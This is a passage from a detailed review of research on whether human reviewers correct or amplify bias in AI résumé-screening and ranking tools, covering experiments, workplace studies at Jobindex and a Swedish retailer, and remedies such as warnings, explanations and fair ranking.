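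People's fears about their jobs might also affect their confidence. *Job Insecurity and Overconfidence Serially Predicts Algorithm Acceptance at Work* (Rafi and Weinhardt, 2025), a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 465 people considered an employer that brought in hiring algorithms, outside experts or student interns. Participants felt less threatened by the algorithms than by the experts or interns. Those who felt more threatened tended to be more overconfident and to use the help less. Random assignment supports the first finding, but the links with overconfidence and use of the help are correlations, and insecure people may differ in other ways.

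### Do time pressure and responsibility matter?

Reviewers probably rely more on the AI when they are in a hurry. The Washington study can't test this because everyone had the same four-minute limit. The best evidence comes from Cecil and colleagues, who changed the time limit between experiments after participants complained that it was too short.

| Time for each résumé | Correct with no advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference |
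|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (students) | 68.2% | 57.6% | 10.6 points |
| 45 seconds (human resources employees) | 68.2% | 55.9% | 12.3 points |
| 60 seconds (students) | 70.6% | 61.1% | 9.5 points |
| No limit (students) | 72.7% | 62.1% | 10.6 points |

People were slightly more accurate with more time, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy about as much when they had no time limit. This is evidence against hurry being the main reason people accept bad recommendations. The test is imperfect because the researchers did not assign people to the time limits at random, and the experiment with no limit had only 143 participants. Volunteers may also hurry even when they have unlimited time. A recruiter with hundreds of files to read might be under far more pressure than anyone in these experiments.

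Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested the effect of responsibility more directly in *Check the box!* (2023). They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. They planted three errors in the ratings for each job, which participants could find only by opening the applicants' detailed pages. One group read that they were responsible for the decision under European data protection law, had to verify the ratings, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

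These participants were more likely to say that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the group that had received only basic instructions. But the software's records of their time, clicks and page visits did not show significantly more checking. With about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. A student in a laboratory also has less to fear from a bad decision than a manager who will be held responsible for it.

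People who are responsible for a decision might also rely on an AI more, hoping to blame it if things go wrong. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine deciding which employees to promote or dismiss. Participants were somewhat more willing to delegate dismissals than promotions to an algorithm, but this depended on whether they had tried the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Overall, their reluctance to use the algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame. That wish may be even weaker in résumé screening, because rejecting an applicant they have never met is probably less unpleasant for people than dismissing a colleague.

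## Which remedies make reviewers better at correcting bias?

Some remedies try to change how reviewers judge candidates, for example by giving them a bias test, a warning or an explanation of the AI's advice. Others reorder the candidates or balance the list. In hiring experiments, warnings made people check more and some explanations made them more confident, but neither clearly improved their choices. Reordering the candidates did change whom people chose.

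In the weighting model, if a reviewer gives the AI's score a weight of 0.5, a 10-point penalty against women lowers each woman's rating by 5 points. A warning that reduces the weight to 0.3 cuts the loss to 3 points, but the reviewer also makes less use of the AI's accurate information. Halving the bias in the software cuts the loss to 2.5 points without reducing the use of that information.

### Does taking a bias test first help?

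The implicit association test is the timed sorting task from the Washington study. A participant might press one key for White faces and words such as "capable", and another for Black faces and words such as "incapable". The pairings then switch. Someone who is faster with the first pairing probably associates White people with high status. The test takes about five minutes, and many employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking one just before screening might make people more wary of stereotypes.

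Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to take the test before or after screening résumés. They report that taking it first can raise the selection of candidates who go against the stereotype by 13%. For high-status jobs, the chance that participants chose mostly Black candidates rose by 13.0 percentage points, and the chance that they chose mostly Hispanic candidates rose by 12.7. For low-status jobs, the chance that they chose mostly Asian candidates fell by 12.6 points.

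None of these comparisons was statistically significant. Each is the larger of the two shifts for its racial group. Based on a rough calculation from the published regression coefficients, the average shift across all three groups was about 8 points for high-status jobs and 3 points for low-status jobs. The significant result (p = .006) was an interaction between task order and job status, so the test moved choices differently for the two kinds of job.

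The regression also uses the decision without AI as its baseline, so this significant result describes choices people made without AI. The table gives rough estimates from the same coefficients. Its last two rows measure reliance on the AI as the difference in White-majority selections between an AI that favoured White candidates and one that favoured non-White candidates.

| | Screening first | Test first |
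|---|---|---|
| White-majority selections without AI, high-status jobs | 57% | 42% |
| White-majority selections without AI, low-status jobs | 35% | 48% |
| Gap between the two severely biased AIs | 77 points | 74 points |
| Gap between the two moderately biased AIs | 59 points | 37 points |

Without AI, people who had not yet taken the test followed the stereotype, favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for badly paid ones. This pattern is not visible in the overall baseline, which averages them with people who had taken the test. The test therefore seems to have reduced people's own stereotyping.

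The test did not clearly make reviewers rely less on the AI, and it made almost no difference when the AI was severely biased. The smaller gap for the moderately biased AI looks promising, but it comes from fewer than 300 decisions. The paper's check of whether task order changed people's response to the AI narrowly missed significance (p = .058). That part of the experiment would be worth repeating with more people.

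Even a real shift away from stereotypes would help only against some AIs. A reviewer who favours non-White candidates for high-status jobs will offset part of the bias of an AI that favours White candidates for those jobs, but she will add to the bias of an AI that also favours non-White candidates.

The effect may also be brief. Participants made the decision without AI first, so those who took the test before screening had just finished it, whereas a reviewer might have trained months earlier. Test scores did not predict participants' choices, so an employer could not use them to pick reviewers. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of reminding people about stereotypes might work as well.

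### Do warnings and reminders help?

To work, a warning must get reviewers to check the AI's ratings, and the checking must lead to better choices. Kupfer and colleagues measured these two steps separately in their dashboard experiment, in which participants chose five of ten applicants for each job.

Everyone read basic instructions for the dashboard. One group also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all relevant information before deciding. Another read the reminder of their legal responsibility. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Five of the ten applicants suited the job better than the rest, so a perfect score was five. Asterisks in the table mark significant differences from the group with basic instructions.

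| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

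By some measures, the warning led people to check more, and they thought they had chosen better, but their choices were not significantly better. The reminder of responsibility did not clearly increase checking, and it did not improve choices either.

The study may have been too small to detect a benefit from the warning, though. In the first job, people who visited more detail pages made better choices, with a correlation of 0.49. The warning raised the number of pages visited by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the correlation reflects how much the extra checking helped, the number of correct choices should have risen by about a third of a standard deviation (0.49 × 0.67 ≈ 0.33), or a quarter of an applicant. It rose by 0.29 of an applicant, but a rise of about 0.4 was needed for statistical significance. The task was also easy, which left little room for improvement.

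The second job showed no sign of a benefit. Participants there checked significantly more only in the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were visible on earlier pages. A warning about the specific kind of error to expect might work better than a general one.

The reminder of responsibility failed, although similar reminders had reduced automation bias in flight simulators. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the other groups may have felt responsible too, because everyone in an experiment expects somebody to evaluate their work. They also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

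The same experiment compared two displays. Half the participants saw one matching percentage for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Both groups checked the pages beyond the opening screen about as much and chose about as well, so the results don't show that a single score encourages people to accept the AI's assessment without looking further. Participants who saw the single score did spend less time on the opening screen (106 seconds instead of 181 for the first job), but perhaps only because there was less to read. Kupfer and colleagues still advise employers to avoid single scores, which goes further than these results justify.

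None of the planted errors involved bias against a group, which is harder to spot from a single file than a missing qualification. The closest test of a warning about discrimination is the Commission study, where participants followed the AI about as often whether or not they knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Reviewers may learn more from seeing a system make errors than from being warned about them. In studies of industrial process control, people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues therefore propose planting errors in hiring software and pointing them out when reviewers miss them. To teach reviewers to spot bias, an employer could plant candidates with matching qualifications but unequal scores. No published study seems to have tested this in hiring.

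### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

If a reviewer can see why the AI rejected someone, she may notice that the reason is wrong. Cecil and colleagues tested this in three experiments with students, using their task of checking résumés against a list of requirements. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw an explanation for it.

The first type of explanation was a heatmap, which coloured the words in the résumé that most influenced the AI's recommendation. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming, so the last experiment used a simpler display with one bar for each requirement, green if the candidate fully met it and red if not. The researchers hoped that participants would be suspicious if the AI rated a candidate "unsuitable" beside a row of green bars.

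| Explanation | Correct with no advice | Correct with advice | Correct with explained advice | Change in the odds of being right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé (328 people) | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | +26% |
| Heatmap, no time limit (143 people) | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | −25% |
| Bars (320 people) | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | +7% |

The last column compares explained with unexplained advice. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. None of the three changes was significant, and they went in different directions. Explanations raised overall accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, which was also not significant. Explanations may still have a small benefit, but they did not stop people from accepting wrong advice.

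People who saw the bars were more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The bars made almost no difference to confidence when the advice was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars helped people spot wrong advice and overrule it with confidence. But these participants were right about as often as those without bars, so much of the extra confidence was probably misplaced.

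Explanations may fail partly because they take effort to read and still leave the reviewer to check the résumé herself. Cecil and colleagues argue that explanations work better when they make checking easier. Employers might instead have to prompt reviewers to engage with the explanations, for example by asking for a written reason.

Explanations could also fail to reveal bias. If the software gives women lower marks for "leadership" than men with the same record, a display of marks by requirement will show a woman with a low leadership mark, which looks like a legitimate reason to reject her. An explanation reveals more if it shows that gender itself counted, although the gender grades in the Commission study did not make people follow the AI less.

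A newer approach is to tell people how fair a recommendation is, as well as the reasons for it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested such explanations on parole decisions, not hiring. They slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias. The paper also suggests that people may shift their decisions towards whichever definition of fairness the explanation uses. If that happened in hiring, the designer who chose the definition would influence who got interviews.

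### Should reviewers judge candidates before they see the AI's view?

*The application of AI in digital HRM* describes how decision-makers may adopt an AI's ranking without properly examining it. Cecil and colleagues compare advice to an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A reviewer who forms her own opinion before seeing the ranking has a different starting point, and may notice when the ranking differs from her opinion.

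No hiring experiment seems to have tested whether judging applicants before seeing a recommendation protects people from a biased one. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people saw an automated ranking before they read about the applicants and others saw it afterwards. Those who read about the applicants first were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable. This suggests reviewers would accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that they would make better decisions.

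Having reviewers score candidates before they see the AI's score would help only if it made them give the AI less weight. Suppose a reviewer scores a woman at 80, sees that the AI gave her 70 because of a 10-point penalty, and settles on 75. The reviewer has passed on half of the penalty, the same as if they had averaged the two scores from the start.

A reviewer's employer would at least have a record of her opinions before and after she saw the AI's scores. If reviewers' scores for women regularly fell after they saw the AI's scores, and their scores for men did not, the employer could see the AI's influence and investigate. But someone would have to read every file without the AI's help, which would remove much of the time saving that led the employer to buy the software.

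### Does changing the list or the ranking work better?

The simplest change to the list is to include equal numbers of men and women. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (*What You See Is What You Get?*, 2019) tested this with more than 4,900 online workers across 14 professions. Each participant read eight short biographies and ranked the four candidates they would recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned male or female names to the biographies at random and made women 25%, 50% or 75% of each list. If gender made no difference, women's share of the choices should have matched their share of the list.

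When women made up half the list, the researchers detected no bias in 10 of the 14 professions. People did not simply reproduce the gender balance of the profession. For example, only about 5% of orthopaedic surgeons are women, but women received 47% of the choices. The four exceptions were obstetrician-gynaecologists (60% of choices went to women), nannies (58%), urologists (47%) and dermatologists (45%). For obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies, the preference for women persisted even when the researchers changed the balance of the list.

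About 100 people judged each kind of list, so a bias of up to 4 points could easily have gone undetected. In some professions, men and women also had opposite preferences that cancelled out, so a fair total did not mean that each person chose fairly.

The participants received no AI advice. This matters because a balanced list ensures that women are available to choose, but the software can still recommend only the men on it. In the Washington study, the qualified candidates were balanced by race, and people still followed the biased recommendations.

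Reordering a ranked list of candidates changes the recommendation itself. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) took three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for errands and odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The researchers asked 1,079 online workers to choose four people from each list, in order of preference, for moving, event staffing or shopping. Participants were told that an algorithm had ranked the candidates partly by how likely they were to do the job successfully.

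Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a "fair" ranking, which fills each place with the highest-scoring person left unless one group is falling below its target share. The target for women was 42%, their share of workers on the site. Since 42% of three places is just over one, and 42% of five is just over two, a woman should appear by about third place and another by about fifth.

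| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| First choice, event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| First choice, shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| All four choices, moving | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| All four choices, event staffing | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| All four choices, shopping | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

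The fair ranking raised women's share of first choices for every job, by up to 17 percentage points. Across all four choices, their share rose by only 2.5 to 5.2 points. The ranking therefore helps more when an employer is filling one position than when it is drawing up a shortlist.

Much of the benefit came from removing the original order. Shuffling the candidates at random produced half to two-thirds of the gain in first choices. An employer who suspects that a ranking is biased but doesn't know which group it harms could also shuffle the candidates, though this would discard any useful information in the order.

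The large gain for moving jobs also depended heavily on one list, in which the women had good reviews and about as much experience as the men. Women's share of first choices rose from 24.6% to 60.7% on that list, but by only 7 to 8 points on each of the other two. On one of those two, the top-ranked man had completed 634 tasks and the three women 41, 141 and 7, so participants had a reason other than gender to prefer him. The candidates were not matched, and the experiment can't show which ranking led to the best hires.

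The fair ranking also helped men when Sühr and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders, making men the minority near the bottom. It raised men's share of first choices by 7 to 10 percentage points. Some participants also had their own ideas of fairness. They knowingly passed over one group for one job and made up for it in another, which would not help a candidate who had applied only for the first job.

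Reordering works because people tend to choose from the top of a list, which is also why a biased ranking does harm. Reviewers don't have to notice the bias or know how to correct it, but the employer has to find it in the software first. Reordering will also help less where reviewers pay little attention to the AI, as in the Commission study. Testing the software alone may not be enough. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* that accurate models improved people's performance but did not always make their choices less biased. An employer comparing two products would therefore need to measure whom its reviewers choose with each.

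## Do working recruiters behave like the people in the experiments?

Working recruiters seem more willing to go against AI recommendations than participants in the Washington study were, but this doesn't always make hiring fairer. At a Danish job portal, recruiters contacted women more often than they would have by following the AI's ranking. At a Swedish retailer, managers received a balanced list from an algorithm and then rejected a disproportionate number of people with non-European names. No published study seems to have randomly assigned recruiters a fair or a biased AI in their ordinary work, probably because the biased one would harm real applicants. The workplace evidence therefore comes mostly from company records and interviews, which are more realistic than experiments but show less clearly what caused the results.

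### What did recruiters at Jobindex do?

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recruiter looks for suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts them about the vacancy. She first sees a list of 100 candidates from an AI that compares the text of the job advertisement with the text of each CV. She can use or skip this list, and she can also search the database herself with keywords and filters. On average, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs for each job and contacted 23 people.

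Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results. When candidates had not stated their gender, Kaya and Bogers inferred it from their first names. They calculated women's impact ratio relative to men, counting everyone whose CV was online that month.

| Candidates | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
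| Contacted through manual search, on jobs where recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted through manual search, after using the list | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted on jobs where recruiters used the list | 0.854 |

The first row shows what would have happened if recruiters had simply contacted the highest-ranked people on the list, up to the number they actually contacted for each job. On the jobs where recruiters used the list, this ratio was slightly higher, at 0.710. The people they chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity:

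(0.791 − 0.710) ÷ (1 − 0.710) ≈ 0.28

Participants in the Aachen study reversed about 42% of the AI's penalty, but this figure is only loosely comparable with the one from Jobindex. The Aachen researchers knew that the applicants were equally qualified, whereas nobody knows what ratio a perfectly fair recruiter would have reached at Jobindex, and it may not be 1.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men, including 10 female electricians and 90 male ones. A recruiter who picks 20 electricians at random will contact about 2 women and 18 men. The ratio of women to men contacted is about 0.11, although she treated every electrician alike.

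Kaya and Bogers partly address this problem by comparing candidates within each of 87 job categories. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in 85% of the categories, including some where most candidates were women, such as childcare (0.73) and nursing (0.87). They contacted women at a higher rate in a few, including executive management (1.39). The mix of jobs therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but men and women in the same category may still differ in experience or in the kind of work they want.

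### Were the recruiters correcting the AI?

Recruiters apparently chose from the AI's candidates in much the same way as from their own search results, which suggests that they weren't reacting to the AI's bias in particular. On jobs where they skipped the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.687 among the candidates they viewed to 0.813 among those they contacted. Among candidates from the list, it rose from 0.650 to 0.791. Both increases closed 40% of the gap to parity.

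Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may want diverse lists, consciously or not, and that closer attention to candidates leads to fairer choices. Recruiters would find it difficult to favour women deliberately when the search results hide gender, although details in a CV may still reveal it.

The women on the list may also have been stronger candidates than the men. If an AI takes 10 points off every woman's score, the weakest woman on its list will really be about 10 points better than the weakest man. A recruiter who judges the listed candidates only on merit will then choose women more often than the AI's ranking would suggest, even if she doesn't know anyone's gender or that the AI is biased. Something similar could happen in a manual search if women's CVs contain fewer of the keywords recruiters search for.

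Nobody has tested this explanation at Jobindex. If it is right, hiding gender from reviewers could help them correct a biased AI, because their own prejudices would be less likely to affect their choices. Participants in the Washington, Commission and Aachen studies could all see names or other signs of the candidates' group.

### Is the combination of AI and manual search the fairest?

Jobs where recruiters used the list ended with a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 where they skipped it. Kaya and Bogers conclude that AI and human recruiting work better together than either alone, and that looking at the recommendations first improves the searches that follow.

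But recruiters decided when to use the list, and they seem to have used it on jobs where women were already better represented. The AI's full list of 100 had a ratio of 0.659 on those jobs and 0.642 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 on the jobs where recruiters skipped the list. The two kinds of job therefore differed by about 0.05 before recruiters chose anyone, or by about 0.03 counting only the AI's top candidates. The difference among the people contacted was 0.04, so the choice of jobs could account for most or all of that difference.

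Kaya and Bogers also report the size of the difference inconsistently. They give it as 0.063 and call it statistically significant, but the two averages they publish are only 0.041 apart. The 0.063 figure matches a different comparison, between manual searches after using the list (0.876) and manual searches alone (0.813).

The ratio rose over the 27 months on jobs where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio among the AI's recommendations also rose, and nobody retrained the model during that time, so perhaps the CVs in the database changed.

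The study has other limits. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired. The gender of about 23% of the people in the database remained unknown, although the trends were similar when the researchers used only self-reported gender. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data.

The study still shows that these recruiters did not simply accept what the AI gave them. The published ratios imply that only about a quarter of the people they contacted on these jobs came from its list:

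(0.876 − 0.854) ÷ (0.876 − 0.791) ≈ 0.26

They found the rest themselves, which participants in the experiments had no way of doing.

### What happened when the algorithm's list was balanced?

Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, studied one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it introduced algorithmic recruitment. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each applicant met the requirements, and the recruiting managers received a list of those who qualified.

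The company wanted a more diverse workforce, but the new process reduced diversity, as Moa Bursell explains in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. The algorithm listed people with non-European-sounding names in proportion to their numbers, and their test results were no worse than other people's, but the managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them. The managers did invite women to interviews in proportion to their numbers on the list.

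Most of the experiments test whether a person will correct a biased AI. In this company, managers received a fairly balanced list and made the outcome less balanced. Their independence from the algorithm was part of the problem, because inviting people from the list at random would have preserved its diversity.

But hiring had been more diverse when the managers ran the whole process themselves, so their own prejudice can't fully explain the result. Working from a list seems to have changed how they chose. Bursell and Roumbanis call this an unintended interaction between people and the algorithm but did not identify its cause. Bursell suggests that managers may have had their own ways of creating diversity in the traditional process, even if these did not always reward merit.

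The list may also have made small prejudices matter more. Once an algorithm has removed the unqualified applicants, the remaining ones are more alike, so a slight preference for Swedish-sounding names will decide more of the choices. This explanation would fit the experiments with closely matched candidates, but the study did not test it. The researchers used company records, not random assignment, so the two processes may have attracted different applicants, for example if the online tests put some people off.

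### What did evaluators do with a real AI's scores?

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) used real applicants for a real job in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, which made their experiment closer to workplace hiring than most. They advertised for a web developer in the US and had a commercial AI score the applicants' written answers to interview questions. They then asked 507 people in the technology sector, 84% of whom had been involved in hiring, to each rate four applicants from 0 to 100. The evaluators knew their ratings would help decide who moved on to the next stage.

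Evaluators who saw names but no AI scores rated men at 74.5 on average and women at 71.6, a gap of 2.9 points. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers hid the names, so it probably came from knowing the applicants' gender. A third group saw both names and AI scores, which were about the same for men and women (30 and 32 on average). In that group, the gap in the evaluators' ratings was 1.1 points.

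The evaluators rarely copied the AI, since only 8% of their ratings were within 5 points of its score. But the scores clearly influenced them. The average rating was 73.1 without AI scores and 56.3 with them, while the AI's own average was 31.3. In the weighting model, this implies a weight of about 0.4 on the AI:

(73.1 − 56.3) ÷ (73.1 − 31.3) ≈ 0.40

The true weight may be lower, because evaluators who saw that the AI gave low marks may have decided to mark everyone more strictly. Still, a weight of 0.4 roughly predicts the smaller gender gap. Evaluators who combined their own 2.9-point gap with the AI's 2-point gap in women's favour would have ended up with:

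0.6 × 2.9 − 0.4 × 2 ≈ 0.9

The reduction in the gap with AI scores was not statistically significant on average (p = .22), even though the gap was significant without the scores and not significant with them. The reduction was significant near the top of the ratings (p = .02), where differences matter more for who gets hired.

By the same arithmetic, if the AI had taken 10 points off every woman's score but otherwise treated men and women alike, the evaluators' gap would have grown to 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.4 × 10, or about 5.7 points. In this model, an AI widens the gap whenever its penalty against women is larger than the evaluators' own, whatever weight they give its scores.

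Avery and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that an AI would need a bias of about 25% against women before it left fewer women among the top applicants than a process without AI. Much of that 25% comes from an earlier stage, in which they told some applicants that an AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. Women were about 18 percentage points more likely to finish their application if they expected an AI, and men were 13 points less likely. Avery and colleagues also assume that evaluators would trust a visibly biased tool as much as a fair one, and that applicants would never hear about its bias.

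### How much control do recruiters think they have?

The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed generally felt in charge, but several described AI tools that did much of the evaluation before a recruiter became involved. One used an automated agent to screen résumés and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to the next interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent did only what she told it to.

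Other recruiters used AI to prepare material for judging candidates. A recruitment director had it turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and a scoring sheet. His team once used a sheet without noticing that one of its items did not belong there. Another recruiter gave hiring managers AI summaries of his interviews, and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

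The experiments don't capture this kind of influence, because their participants saw an explicit recommendation and could compare it with the candidate's record. If a summary leaves out a woman's experience of leading a team, a manager who reads only the summary can't notice the omission, and can make a biased choice even while making up their own mind.

Some of the recruiters were much less trusting. One said she did not trust AI to screen candidates, and others became suspicious when a résumé matched the job too well, because they assumed the applicant had written it with AI. Some then relied on gut instinct and on whether the person would fit the company's culture. These judgements don't depend on the AI, but they leave plenty of room for prejudice. One recruiter acknowledged that her own bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring".

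Recruiters may also find it hard to refuse a tool that their employer wants them to use. One said that using AI to be more productive would be a goal for every department in the company the following year. A junior recruiter worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough may lose the skill they need to overrule it, although a single interview can't show whether that has happened.

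These accounts come from only 22 volunteers. Surati and colleagues looked for people who already used generative AI in hiring. They contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three they found in other ways. They did not observe anyone's decisions, so the interviews can't show how often recruiters defer to AI or whether their choices were biased.

### What differs between the laboratory and the workplace?

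The table compares the Washington, Commission and Aachen experiments with conditions at work.

| | In the experiments | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Mostly none in Washington and Aachen, professionals in the Commission study | Usually some, but it varies |
| Stakes | Small payments, no real job | Real applicants, sometimes future colleagues |
| Number of candidates | 2 to 8 at a time | About 106 CVs viewed for each job at Jobindex |
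| Feedback on choices | None during the task | Some, but rarely about rejected candidates |
| Searching for others | Not possible | Possible at Jobindex |
| Candidates the AI did not favour | Always visible | Often visible only to someone who looks for them |

Expertise seems to make people rely less on an AI, though the evidence is mixed. The professionals in the Commission study followed AI advice far less than the online participants in the Washington study did, but the tasks also differed. In the web-developer experiment, seeing AI scores lowered ratings by about 12 points among evaluators who had hired web developers before, and by about 22 points among those who had not. But Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that French recruiters with more expertise followed an algorithm's bad advice more often.

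Greater independence helps only if the person's own judgement is good. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI separately assess 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' success in the labour market a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how recruiters scored the later ones.

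The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have followed them. The comparison of predictions may also overstate the AI's accuracy. Most of the largest US companies use this tool, and if some of them used it to assess the same applicants, its scores would partly have predicted its own later recommendations. But the results suggest that an experienced recruiter's disagreement with an AI is not, by itself, a sign that she is correcting a mistake.

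**Higher stakes** could make a recruiter more careful, because her choice affects a real person, or more likely to follow the AI, because a poor choice is easier to defend if the software recommended it. The web-developer evaluators knew that their ratings mattered to real applicants and still gave the AI considerable weight, but each received $20 whatever they decided, so they had little at stake themselves. The Swedish managers had real vacancies to fill, and their choices reduced diversity.

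It also matters whether choosing one candidate means rejecting another. Jobindex recruiters contact 23 people for each job, so adding a woman seldom means dropping a man. A manager with one vacancy has to reject all but one candidate, and may choose differently.

**Time** is probably shorter at work than in the experiments when there are many applicants. Participants in Washington had about 48 seconds for each résumé. At that pace, a recruiter would need 32 hours to read the roughly 2,400 applications that the average position in the pymetrics data received. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month. However, they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each CV. In the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, wrong advice also harmed decisions about as much when people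 had unlimited time.

Recruiters get limited feedback at work. Jobindex recruiters can see how candidates respond, but about 71% of the people they contacted never replied, while 15% responded positively and 14% negatively. A reply shows whether someone is interested in the job, not whether she would be good at it. Recruiters also learn nothing about people they never contact, so if the AI ranks a woman too low, they may never find out. Jobs with a higher female-to-male ratio had a very slightly higher rate of positive replies, which offers some reassurance that fairness does not hurt recruitment.

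Recruiters who are free to search further can get around a biased list if they use that freedom and their own searches are fairer. Both conditions seem to have held at Jobindex. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, possibly because they all used the same search tool, which hid candidates' gender.

Whether reviewers see the candidates the AI rejected may matter most. Participants in the experiments could always choose a candidate whom the AI had marked down, but a reviewer in high-volume hiring may see only the people who passed. Suppose the software passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 equally qualified women, and a reviewer then interviews one in five of the remaining men and one in five of the remaining women. She will interview 10 men and 7 women, so the impact ratio is still 0.70 even though she chose both at the same rate. To interview equal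 numbers, she would have to choose women at nearly one and a half times the rate she chooses men, without having seen any of the women the software rejected.

Some employers try to prevent this by requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that a balanced shortlist doesn't necessarily lead to more diverse hires, even when the hiring manager has no gender bias. It helps less when the algorithm and the manager look for the same qualities. If 90 men and 10 women of similar average ability apply, and the algorithm shortlists the best five of each, the best man will usually outscore the best woman because he comes from a much larger pool. A manager who uses the same criteria as the algorithm will usually hire him. The women have a better chance if the manager looks for qualities that the algorithm did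 not measure.
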